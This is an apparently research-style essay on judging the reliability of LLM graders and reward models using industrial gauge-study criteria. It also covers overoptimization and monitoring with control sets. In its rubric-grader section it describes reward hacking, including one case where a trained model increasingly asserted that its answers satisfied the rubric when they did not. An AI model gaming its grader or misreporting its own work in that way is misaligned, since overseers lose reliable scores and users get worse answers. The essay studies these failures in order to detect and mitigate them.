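Suppose a score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed. If a response scores above average, part of its lead is probably quality and part luck. The expected split follows the variances, so quality accounts for V(R) / (V(R) + V(E)) of the lead, which is the reliability:

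**expected true gain = reliability × apparent gain**

The apparent gain over the average candidate depends on how many candidates there are. The highest of 16 normally distributed scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores have a reliability of 0.85, the expected true gain over the average candidate is 0.85 × 1.77, or 1.50 standard deviations of the scores.

| Candidates | Apparent gain | True gain, reliability 0.85 | True gain, reliability 0.50 |
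|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.50 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.13 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.76 | 1.62 |

The exaggeration grows with the number of candidates, but so does the true gain. Independent, normally distributed noise makes selection less effective and makes its results look better than they are, but it never makes a wider search harmful.

Reliability here must be measured among the candidates, which for best-of-n are responses to one prompt. By the same reasoning, Landesberg's measure, the share of the possible gain that a judge recovers, should equal the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality within prompts. Landesberg's results for five judges on a smaller sample of 500 prompts fit this prediction well.

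| Judge | Correlation, all responses | Correlation, same prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

These are LLM judges, but the same algebra applies to reward models. A team could estimate the within-prompt correlation on a few hundred labelled prompts and use it to predict roughly what selection will achieve.

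*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested the rule on models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best if it outscored the current one. The noise came from the small number of test questions. With 16 questions, the winner's true lead over the average candidate was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. After many rounds with the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on fresh questions, compared with 1 to 5 points higher when 256 questions were used.

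### Heavy tails and systematic errors

Hu and Tang also found that the formula was too optimistic where a few rewrites had extreme effects. Extreme errors in the reward model can make it even more optimistic. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model scores 99% of responses perfectly but adds 10 points to a random 1%. Its reliability is about 0.50. With 16 candidates, there is an 85% chance that none has the bonus, and the true gain from selecting the highest-scoring one averages 1.5. With 100 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the bonus, in which case the selected response usually has only average quality. The true gain falls to about 1.1, whereas multiplying the apparent gain by the reliability would predict 3.7.

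A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and true quality isn't, a very high score is most likely due to a huge error, and a wider search mainly finds bigger errors.

Developers usually add a penalty to keep the trained model from moving too far from its starting point. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each response. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The trained model can raise its average reward greatly by giving slightly more probability to responses whose rewards are far too high. This barely changes the distribution of responses, so the penalty stays small, and true quality needn't improve. When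 the errors have lighter tails, quality can still rise despite the flawed reward.

A systematic error can cause trouble even without extreme values. Suppose a reward model overrates answers of more than 2,000 words, and these make up one in a thousand responses in the validation set. The error hardly affects the reward model's measured accuracy. But if training against it teaches another model to write at that length, the error affects nearly every response. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves more generally that a model can be accurate on average and still predict gains that are entirely illusory, because optimization moves towards the cases where its predictions are least accurate. Held-out validation data don't help if they come from the distribution before optimization.

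### A part that adapts to its gauge

A mild form of this problem occurs in factories. If a gauge reads too high, a machinist who adjusts the lathe until the readings look right will make every part too small. Reinforcement learning is closer to a lathe that produces thousands of odd shapes and keeps whichever ones the gauge misreads. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. After thousands of rounds, the responses may be quite unlike those the developer used to train and test the reward model.

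In the classic experiment, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimized against the proxies. The gold score at first rose with the proxy score, then fell. This is overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the stage at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

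*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve that fitted those results as:

**gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)**

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. The gold reward peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level where log d = α/β. The gain is therefore gone once d reaches e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak. The same curve fitted methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, so dropping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

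A validation study before training would have measured the proxy only near d = 0, where it worked. The proxy's own readings don't show the peak either. The reward likewise kept rising in both of Lai and colleagues' runs.

### Rubric graders in training

Developers increasingly train models on scores from an LLM judge that applies a written rubric, and the same failure has appeared there. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall on tasks outside the training set. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which models met the literal criteria of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers fell. According to *MetaRubric* (2026), Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two causes: the judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important.

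*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a case in which the judge was wrong. As training went on, the model stated more and more often that its answer satisfied the rubric, even when the answer lacked the derivation or explanation the user had asked for. After 600 steps, all eight answers to a prompt got full marks in 41.2% of cases, so the rubric score could no longer distinguish between those answers.

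Other failures come from how the criteria are combined. A rubric score is usually a weighted sum of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total positive weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that easy criteria can make up for a missing critical one. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives four points for stating the maximum safe dose and one point for each of six presentation criteria. An answer that meets all six but omits the dose scores 0.6, while one that states the dose and meets only one of the six scores 0.5. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

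*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions an earlier countermeasure of adding criteria that penalize the tricks. RubricArmor searches for answers that exploit a rubric and repairs it before training. Rubric Dropout scores a random subset of the criteria at each step, so the rubric varies between steps. MetaRubric revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors.

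### What ensembles add

If retrained reward models disagree about a response, its score is probably unreliable. An ensemble can take this disagreement into account by using the lowest score from its models instead of the average. Suppose three reward models give a padded answer 9, 8 and 2, and a plain answer 6, 6 and 5. The padded answer has the higher average, but the plain answer wins on the lowest score. Reward scores have no natural zero, so the team must first put the three models on a common scale, for example by subtracting each model's average for the prompt.

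*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested whether ensembles reduce overoptimization, using a gold reward model as the truth. An ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, there was no overoptimization when candidates were ranked by the ensemble's lowest score, or by its average score minus a penalty for disagreement among its members. In PPO, these methods reduced overoptimization but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

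Banerjee and colleagues used the disagreement in training to make the model move less towards responses with uncertain scores. In a toy problem with three possible responses, ordinary training left the model worse than it started 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for the cautious version. The toy problem assumes the most favourable case, in which the errors are independent and their variances are known.

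An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. If the third reward model also overrated padding and gave the padded answer a 9, the lowest score would be 8 and the padded answer would win. In *Helping or Herding?*, reward models built on the same pretrained model tended to overrate the same responses, so the ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. As with panels of judges, ten reward models with correlated errors may be only as reliable as two or three with independent errors.

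### Checking again during training

A one-time validation can show how accurately a reward model ranks a particular kind of response and how well it withstands particular rewordings. It can also support using the reward model for best-of-n selection from a fixed model, with n up to about the number of candidates tested. It can't show whether the reward model's scores will be accurate after another model has trained against it, because that model's responses don't exist yet.

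One answer is to retrain the reward model as the responses change. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds, each time collecting preferences on the latest model's responses, training a new reward model and then optimizing against it. Overoptimization shrank each round. Training the reward model on all the preferences collected so far, rather than only the newest, worked best. The gains mostly faded after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. The models were tiny (the one being optimized had 410 million parameters) and a gold reward model replaced the human labellers, so the number of rounds is unlikely to carry over to a large system.

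Two other methods need fewer new labels or none. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on the old preferences, but gives more weight to responses that the current model is likely to write. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) makes small updates to the reward model during training, using information from inside the model it scores. Neither method replaces new labels entirely, because reweighting can't supply a judgment about a kind of response that no labeller has seen.

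A modest number of human comparisons can reveal serious overoptimization. Suppose the reward for the same 100 prompts has risen by about two points per response since the start of training. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people should prefer the new response about 88% of the time. If they prefer it in only 60 of the 100 cases, the 95% interval for the true rate is 50% to 69%, so much of the apparent gain is error. A team that repeats this comparison every few hundred training steps can see when human preference starts to fall short of the reward model's prediction and go back to an earlier version of the model.

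Choosing the version with the best human result also selects on a noisy score, so the winner's result will be somewhat too high. The team needs to measure the final gain on prompts it hasn't used to make any choice. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 such prompts removed the overestimate on average, although a single estimate was still typically off by about six percentage points.

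## What industrial acceptance criteria would demand

Once a factory has estimated a gauge's error, it has to decide whether to use the gauge. AIAG publishes the best-known limits for this decision, and few of the graders researchers have studied would meet them. But statisticians disagree about whether the limits make sense even for factory gauges.

### AIAG's limits for scores

AIAG's main criterion is percent study variation, which compares measurement error with the spread of all the readings.

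| Percent study variation | AIAG's verdict | AIAG's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | Generally acceptable | Especially useful for sorting parts |
| 10 to 30 | May be acceptable for some uses | Weigh the importance of the measurement against the cost of the gauge and of rework, and get the customer's approval |
| Over 30 | Unacceptable | Make every effort to improve the measurement, for example by averaging several readings |

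The number of distinct categories should also be at least 5. This is slightly stricter than the 30% limit, because a gauge needs a percent study variation of about 27% or less to reach 5 categories. One example gauge in the manual falls between the two limits, with a percent study variation of 27.9% and only 4 categories, but the sample report still calls it acceptable for process control.

AIAG warns that using these limits as the only test is "NOT an acceptable practice". One reason is that the percentages are estimates. In the same example, the 90% confidence limits for the standard deviation of measurement error are 0.24 and 1.03, so the true percentage could plausibly be from 22% to 70%. Fixed limits also give suppliers an incentive to manipulate the study, either by leaving out a real source of variation or by choosing parts that differ more than those in normal production. A team could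 make a grader look better in the same ways, by testing only one prompt or by adding absurdly harmful responses.

The acceptable amount of error also depends on the use. AIAG points out that a cheap room thermostat with a percent study variation of up to 30% is good enough for comfort, while a laboratory where small temperature changes affect results needs a better one.

AIAG also expects a gauge to detect differences as small as a tenth of the expected variation. A rating from 1 to 5 can't do this when the responses fill the whole scale, because each step is a quarter of the range.

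A gauge's bias is generally acceptable if zero lies within the bias's 95% confidence interval, so a noisy gauge passes more easily. In the check of Petri's judges, for example, Claude Opus 5 had a bias of −0.15 and an average absolute error of 1.60 when it scored one quality at a time. If its errors are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 2.0, and with 65 transcripts any bias smaller than about half a point would pass. AIAG therefore tells teams to check repeatability before bias.

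### AIAG's limits for verdicts

For go/no-go gauges, AIAG gives example limits for each inspector's error rates and effectiveness (the share of parts judged correctly every time).

| AIAG's verdict | Effectiveness | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | at least 90% | at most 2% | at most 5% |
| Marginal | at least 80% | at most 5% | at most 10% |
| Unacceptable | under 80% | over 5% | over 10% |

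AIAG admits that no theory supports these numbers. It calls them heuristic, based on individual "beliefs" about what will pass as acceptable, and says the final decision should depend on the consequences for the customer.

The manual's study is too small to test its 2% limit for misses. Each inspector judged 16 bad parts three times, for 48 verdicts, so one miss gives a miss rate of 2.1%. Only an inspector with no misses could have been acceptable, and all three were unacceptable. To show with 95% confidence that a grader's miss rate is below 2%, a team needs about 149 harmful responses and no misses. To show with the same confidence that its false alarm rate is below 5%, the team needs about 59 harmless responses and no false alarms.

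For rare failures, these limits are too lenient, because with a 5% false alarm rate most of the flagged outputs would be harmless.

### Wheeler's objections

The statistician Donald Wheeler has criticised AIAG's method since at least 1992. According to *Problems With Gauge R&R Studies* (Wheeler, 2011), General Motors developed the procedure in the 1960s and AIAG took it over in 1989 without correcting some fundamental problems. In a comment under the article, Wheeler recalls presenting most of the objections to the AIAG group at a 1992 conference. The group gave Wheeler an award but changed very little. *Problems With the AIAG Gauge R&R Study* (Wheeler, 2021) repeats the criticism.

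Part of the objection is that percentages of the total standard deviation don't add up to 100%, because variances add but standard deviations don't. In an example from SPC for Excel's *Acceptance Criteria for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* (2018), which defends Wheeler's approach, three people each measured five parts twice. Repeatability was 28.4% of the total standard deviation, differences between people were 15.2%, and differences between parts were 94.7%, for a sum of 138%. Ermer makes the same point in *Improved Gage R&R Measurement Studies* and concludes that such percentages exaggerate the effect of every source of variation.

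Switching to variances wouldn't change any decision by itself, because the limits change to match. Minitab's *Is my measurement system acceptable?* lists limits of 1% and 9% of the variance, which are the squares of 10% and 30%.

The more serious objection is that nobody has justified the acceptance limits, and they rule out useful gauges. Wheeler instead judges a gauge by whether it can detect a change in a process. The factory plots averages of small groups of parts on a control chart, a graph with limits that random variation rarely crosses. Measurement error widens the scatter on the chart, so a real shift is harder to see. If the reliability is ρ, a process shift of three standard errors looks like a shift of only 3√ρ standard errors on the chart.

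With a reliability of 0.80, for example, the shift looks like 2.68 standard errors. The chart gives an alarm when an average is more than three standard errors from its usual value, and after this shift each average has a 38% chance of causing one. The chance of at least one alarm in ten averages is 1 − 0.62¹⁰, or about 99%. Wheeler divides gauges into four classes on this basis.

| Class | Reliability | Percent study variation | Weakening of the signal | Chance of detecting the shift |
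|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 to 1.00 | up to 45 | less than 11% | at least 99% |
| Second | 0.50 to 0.80 | 45 to 71 | 11% to 29% | 88% to 99% |
| Third | 0.20 to 0.50 | 71 to 89 | 29% to 55% | 40% to 88% |
| Fourth | below 0.20 | over 89 | more than 55% | 3% to 40% |

Even third-class gauges detect the shift at least 92% of the time if the factory adds further tests, such as checking for eight averages in a row on the same side of the centre line.

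### What the defenders reply

One reader of Wheeler's articles explains that engineers in 1962 did the calculations by hand, which caused more error than the choice of formula. The reader also complains that Wheeler cares only about control charts and offers no way to judge a gauge against a specification.

The second complaint is partly unfair. Wheeler (2010), in *The Intraclass Correlation Coefficient*, treats sorting parts and tracking a process as separate uses of a gauge, and refers readers to earlier articles on sorting. But the four classes cover only tracking, so a first-class gauge may still be bad at deciding whether a particular part is within its limits. Minitab traces AIAG's criteria to an industry with tight tolerances, and Wheeler's to efforts to detect shifts in a process average.

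Wheeler argued that a gauge can still detect lasting shifts when it contributes up to 80% of the variance, and that studying the gauge before starting a control chart is probably a waste of time. In *We Do Need Good Measurement Systems*, Steiner and MacKay (2017) reject both the argument and the conclusion, and say it is valuable to know a gauge's variability and stability. In *We All Have to Use Less Than Perfect Data*, Wheeler (2017) replies that the trick is to learn to live with imperfect measurements.

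Wheeler's argument is weaker for graders because it assumes that measurement error is random scatter. A judge biased toward a new model's style raises that model's average score. A team that started charting without studying its judge couldn't tell from the chart whether the increase reflected a real change in the model.

### The same judges under both standards

The three judges in the worked example had a percent study variation of 38.7%, which AIAG considers unacceptable. Their reliability of 0.85 puts them in Wheeler's first class. The table converts between the scales.

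| Reliability | Percent study variation | Distinct categories | AIAG | Wheeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10.0 | 14 | Limit of the best category | First class |
| 0.93 | 26.5 | 5 | Middle category | First class |
| 0.91 | 30.0 | 4 | Limit of the middle category | First class |
| 0.85 | 38.7 | 3 | Unacceptable | First class |
| 0.80 | 44.7 | 2 | Unacceptable | Limit of first class |
| 0.50 | 70.7 | 1 | Unacceptable | Limit of second class |
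| 0.20 | 89.4 | 1 | Unacceptable | Limit of third class |

A gauge needs a reliability of about 0.93 to meet both Wheeler's criteria and AIAG's requirement of five categories. SAS's worked example of Wheeler's method has a reliability of 0.9327, which is just enough.

Each standard is reasonable for some uses of the worked example's judges. A team that charts the average harmfulness of a chatbot's replies every week would lose little by using one of these judges. The chart would detect a shift of three standard errors within ten weeks 99.5% of the time. A team that blocks individual replies needs each reading to be accurate, and a judge that distinguishes only three categories is poorly suited to that.

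Every ratio in the table depends on the responses as well as the judges. With half the spread between responses, the worked example's reliability fell to 0.59, which is only second class. If the team added extreme responses until the variance between responses rose from 2.55 to 10, reliability would be 0.96, percent study variation would fall to 20.8%, and the number of distinct categories would be six. The judges would no longer be unacceptable under AIAG's criteria, even though their errors hadn't changed.

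A fixed scale also limits how low a grader's percent study variation can be for a given error. Scores from 0 to 10 vary most when half the responses score 0 and half score 10, which gives a standard deviation of 5. Even then, a grader with an error standard deviation of 0.67 would have a percent study variation of 13%. Getting under 10% would require an error standard deviation of about 0.5 or less, whichever responses were used.

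### A threshold of 0.7, and a perfect scorer that gets 0.52

Researchers who study LLM judges have begun to set their own thresholds. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Junhyuk Choi and colleagues give a judge four versions of the same prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. A statistical model estimates each response's quality from the ratings. Reliability is the variance of these estimates divided by the sum of that variance and their average uncertainty.

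Choi and colleagues require a reliability above 0.7, a threshold conventional in psychology, and take a low value as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". In factory terms, a reliability of 0.7 corresponds to a percent study variation of 55% and two distinct categories. The comparison is loose because each estimate combines ratings from four prompts, but 0.7 is clearly a much more lenient threshold than AIAG's.

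In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (September 2026), Louis Zhu objects that low reliability may be due to the responses rather than the judge. The judges in the worked example pass the 0.7 threshold on the original responses but fail it on the less varied ones. A reliability below 0.7 is therefore a reason not to use a judge on that set of responses, but it doesn't prove that the model can't judge.

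Louis Zhu's own experiment tests a related statistic, KR-20, which exam boards use to check whether the questions in a test rank pupils consistently. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten facts, and each answer included a random selection of them, so the correct verdicts were known exactly. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided which facts each answer contained. KR-20 treats the checklist like a ten-question exam:

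**KR-20 = (10/9) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of total scores)**

Here p is the share of answers that contain a given fact. On the 180 answers for which Haiku returned usable verdicts, the statistic was 0.5223 for Haiku and would have been 0.5231 for a scorer that made no mistakes.

KR-20 is high when answers that contain one fact also tend to contain the others. Zhu had chosen the facts at random, so this tendency was weak. About 55% of the possible facts were present, so the sum of p(1 − p) is about 2.47, and the correct total scores had a variance of 4.67. KR-20 is therefore (10/9) × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or about 0.52, and calculating it requires no information about a judge.

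Simulations confirmed that KR-20 depends heavily on the set of answers. With the judge's error rate fixed at Haiku's 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 when all answers had the same chance of containing each fact to 0.68 when that chance varied widely between answers. When the chance varied most, raising the judge's error rate from zero to 5% lowered KR-20 by only 0.04.

Haiku's KR-20 was close to the perfect scorer's partly by luck. Independent errors at Haiku's rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. But Haiku's errors clustered in particular answers, which made those answers seem to differ more than they did and brought KR-20 back up.

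Two other borrowed statistics had similar problems. The dependability index for a pass mark was only 0.54 to 0.68 for the perfect scorer, because it isn't a probability of being right. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85 for the perfect scorer, because it estimates whether an answer would still pass with a different checklist. For comparison, Haiku's pass-or-fail decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the pass mark.

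This criticism applies only partly to a gauge study. A gauge study with several judges counts only disagreement between readings as error, so it would give error-free judges a reliability of exactly 1. But if there is any error, the reliability it reports depends on the spread of the responses, as KR-20 does.

Louis Zhu recommends reporting any reliability figure with the spread of the responses and, where correct labels exist, the figure a perfect scorer would get. Error rates are more useful for improving the judge. Haiku marked 10.4% of absent facts as present and 0.1% of present facts as absent. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those lines would be a sensible first step.

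The experiment used one judge and 13 usable questions, and Haiku's output was unusable for 30 of the 210 answers. Counting every verdict on those answers as wrong would raise the error rate from 4.72% to 18.3%. These limits affect the estimates of Haiku's accuracy, but not the algebra behind the 0.52.

### Comparing the error with a tolerance

A factory can avoid the problem of spread by comparing measurement error with the tolerance, the range within which a part is acceptable. SPC for Excel's *Tale of Two Precision to Tolerance Ratios* gives AIAG's formula:

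**error as a share of tolerance = 6 × error standard deviation / (upper limit − lower limit)**

The multiplier is 6 because nearly all normally distributed errors fall within three standard deviations of their mean. In the article's example, the limits are 225 and 305, so if the error standard deviation were 4, six standard deviations would equal 30% of the tolerance. AIAG recommends this comparison for deciding whether parts conform to a specification. The test parts then don't have to represent the whole range of production, because their spread isn't part of the calculation.

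Suppose a safety policy accepts harmfulness scores from 0 to 5. A single judge from the worked example has an error standard deviation of 0.67, so six standard deviations would cover 6 × 0.67 / 5, or 80%, of this range. Reducing that to below 30% would require averaging the scores of eight such judges.

Most safety policies have only one limit, a pass mark, so a guard band is often more practical. This is a range around the pass mark where one reading isn't enough to decide. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.67, 95% of them are smaller than 1.96 × 0.67, or about 1.3 points. With a pass mark of 5, the team would pass responses that score below 3.7, reject those above 6.3, and have the rest graded again or reviewed by a person.

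If misses matter more than false alarms, the team can use a band on one side only and pass everything below 3.9. A response whose true score is exactly 5 would then have a 5% chance of passing.

A guard band requires more human review when more responses fall inside it. In the worked example, scores average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 1.73. If they are roughly normal, 55% of them lie within 1.3 points of a pass mark of 5, which is probably too many for people to read. Averaging three judges narrows the band to about 0.8 points on either side, which lowers the share to 36%. With one judge and a pass mark of 8, the share would be 16%.

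AIAG's method for finding a similar zone for go/no-go gauges is to sort the parts by size and measure the gap between the last part that everyone always accepted and the first that everyone always rejected. In the manual's example, the gaps at the two tolerance limits averaged 0.024, or 24% of the 0.100 tolerance. Safety teams could do the same with responses that experts have ranked by severity. The example is also a reason for caution about AIAG's thresholds, because 24% falls in the middle category, while the inspectors' miss rates with the same gauge were all unacceptable.

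When the objects being measured are whole models, the tolerance is the smallest gap that would change a decision. If a team would switch models for an improvement of 0.2 points, AlpacaEval 2 with one judge isn't good enough, however high its reliability, because it can detect a gap of 0.41 points at best. The drawback is that the team has to choose the tolerance itself.

### Published graders against the limits

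None of the studies in the next two tables used factory limits. The tables apply those limits to their published figures.

| Grader and task | Reliability | Percent study variation | AIAG | Wheeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, one safety verdict | 0.22 | 88 | Unacceptable | Third class |
| Messing, one political rating from 1 to 5 | at least 0.72 | at most 53 | Unacceptable | At least second class |
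| Anand, one judge comparing models on MT-Bench | at most 0.80 | at least 45 | Unacceptable | At best second class |
| Anand, one judge comparing models on Arena-Hard | at most 0.92 | at least 29 | At best middle category | At best first class |
| Anand, one judge choosing between pairs | at most 0.99 | at least 12 | At best middle category | At best first class |

Anand's values are ceilings that assume unlimited test questions. Even the highest, 0.986, falls outside AIAG's best rating. The ceiling for Arena-Hard is within the 30% limit but gives only four distinct categories. The ceiling of 0.798 for MT-Bench misses Wheeler's first class by 0.002, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate.

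The rows are not a ranking of graders, because each study used a different set of objects.

AIAG's limits for verdicts give equally severe results.

| Grader | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% (acceptable) | 12% (unacceptable) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% (marginal) | 12% (unacceptable) |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% (unacceptable) | 22% (unacceptable) |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 73% (unacceptable) | 4.5% (acceptable) |
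| Claude Haiku 4.5 on checklists | 10.4% (unacceptable) | 0.1% (acceptable) |

The first three rows come from the unaltered responses in the study by Eiras and colleagues, the fourth from Wan and colleagues, and the last from Louis Zhu, where the fault to detect is a missing fact. No grader is acceptable on both measures. WildGuard's 2% is one miss among 50 harmful responses, with a 95% interval from nearly zero to 11%, so even its acceptable result is uncertain.

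Adopting AIAG's numbers unchanged would therefore rule out nearly every grader, including some that are good enough for charting averages. It would be more useful to base the limit on the decision the scores will support and the consequences of getting it wrong. The team should run a small pilot to measure the noise before fixing the limit. Zhu and Zhang's gates were unreachable because they hadn't done this first. The team should also require the whole confidence interval to meet the limit, so that a grader can't pass by luck in a small study.

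### Qualifying a grader and keeping it qualified

AIAG divides gauge testing into two phases. A team first checks that the gauge measures the right thing and has the statistical properties its use requires, then monitors it for deterioration.

For a grader, the first phase would be a qualification study on responses like those it will score in use. It would include a crossed gauge study, a comparison with reference labels, and enough labelled responses near the pass mark to estimate misses and false alarms. AIAG says only that the number of samples should be "enough", but the calculations above give rough figures, such as 149 harmful responses to test for a miss rate below 2%.

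The second phase needs a control set, a fixed collection of responses that the grader rescores on a schedule. AIAG recommends measuring a master part three to five times every day or week, at different times of day, and suggests separate masters for the low, middle and high parts of the range. In its example, a team measured one part five times per shift until it had 20 groups of readings. The overall average was 6.02, and all 20 group averages stayed within the limits of 5.75 and 6.30, so the team judged the gauge stable.

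The limits on such a chart are usually three standard errors from the average. Suppose a judge from the worked example scores the same 60 control responses once a week. Because the responses and the judge stay the same, only the repeat variance of 0.15 affects the weekly average. Its standard error is √(0.15 / 60), or 0.05, so the limits are 0.15 points on either side. If an update makes the judge 0.2 points harsher on everything, the chance of an alarm is 84% at the next check and 97% within the next two. Without any change, about one check in 370 would give a false alarm.

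Real limits should come from the scatter of the first 20 or so checks, because the noise may be larger than the formula predicts. In Zhu and Zhang's tests, some days were noisier than others. Twenty weekly checks would take almost five months, so it makes sense to run them daily at first.

The weekly average may also stay the same if an update makes the judge harsher on some responses and more lenient on others. A second chart could show how far each response's score typically moves from its own earlier average.

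For verdicts, a team can chart the number of control responses that the grader flags. AIAG notes that the expected number should be greater than 4, so if a grader flags 1% of harmless responses, its control set needs more than 400 of them. The usual limits for such counts assume a fresh sample each time. The count varies less when the same responses are used every week, so those limits would be too wide, and the team should again base its limits on the scatter it has observed.

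AIAG suggests making these checks blind, so that the operator doesn't know the gauge is being assessed. People may work differently when they know they are part of a study. With a grader, the control responses should be mixed in with ordinary ones, in the same format, and go through the same software. The people who write the prompt shouldn't see the control set, or they may adjust the prompt until it works on those responses.

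Control sets also become outdated. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* treats maintenance as a separate phase, after set-up, implementation and use. A control set built from last year's models may contain obvious failures that current models no longer produce, and a judge's scores could stay stable on those while drifting on subtler failures. The team can replace part of the set at a time and score the old and new responses together before retiring the old ones.

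If a grader fails a check, evaluators can rescore the saved transcripts with a working grader, going back to the last successful check. Factories don't always have this option, because they may already have shipped the parts.

Any change to the judge model, prompt, rubric or scale creates a different instrument, which needs to be requalified. Choi and colleagues apply this rule to prompts with a new structure, but treat typos and synonyms as noise that a good judge should withstand. Zhang's results suggest a stricter rule, since surface wording alone greatly changed the share of answers judged harmful. A team could run the control set after every edit, however small, and repeat the full study after a change of model or rubric. AIAG advises keeping the numbers of parts, inspectors and trials the same each time so the results are comparable.

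A grader may also need requalification even if it hasn't changed. If it scores a new model that writes in a style that wasn't in the qualification study, the old error rates may no longer apply, as the tests with responses rewritten as stories showed.

### Official guidance

Official guidance calls for sound measurement in general terms. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that organisations report measures of uncertainty, and that they evaluate and document how effective their own testing methods are. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) is also voluntary. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means the results should be correct for the test itself, hold outside it, and be repeatable by others.

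A gauge study would be good evidence of reproducibility under the EU code, and a control set would help show that testing methods remain effective, as NIST asks. But neither document sets a numerical limit for a grader's error, so developers have to choose their own. Outsiders can assess those choices only if developers publish them along with the grader's results.
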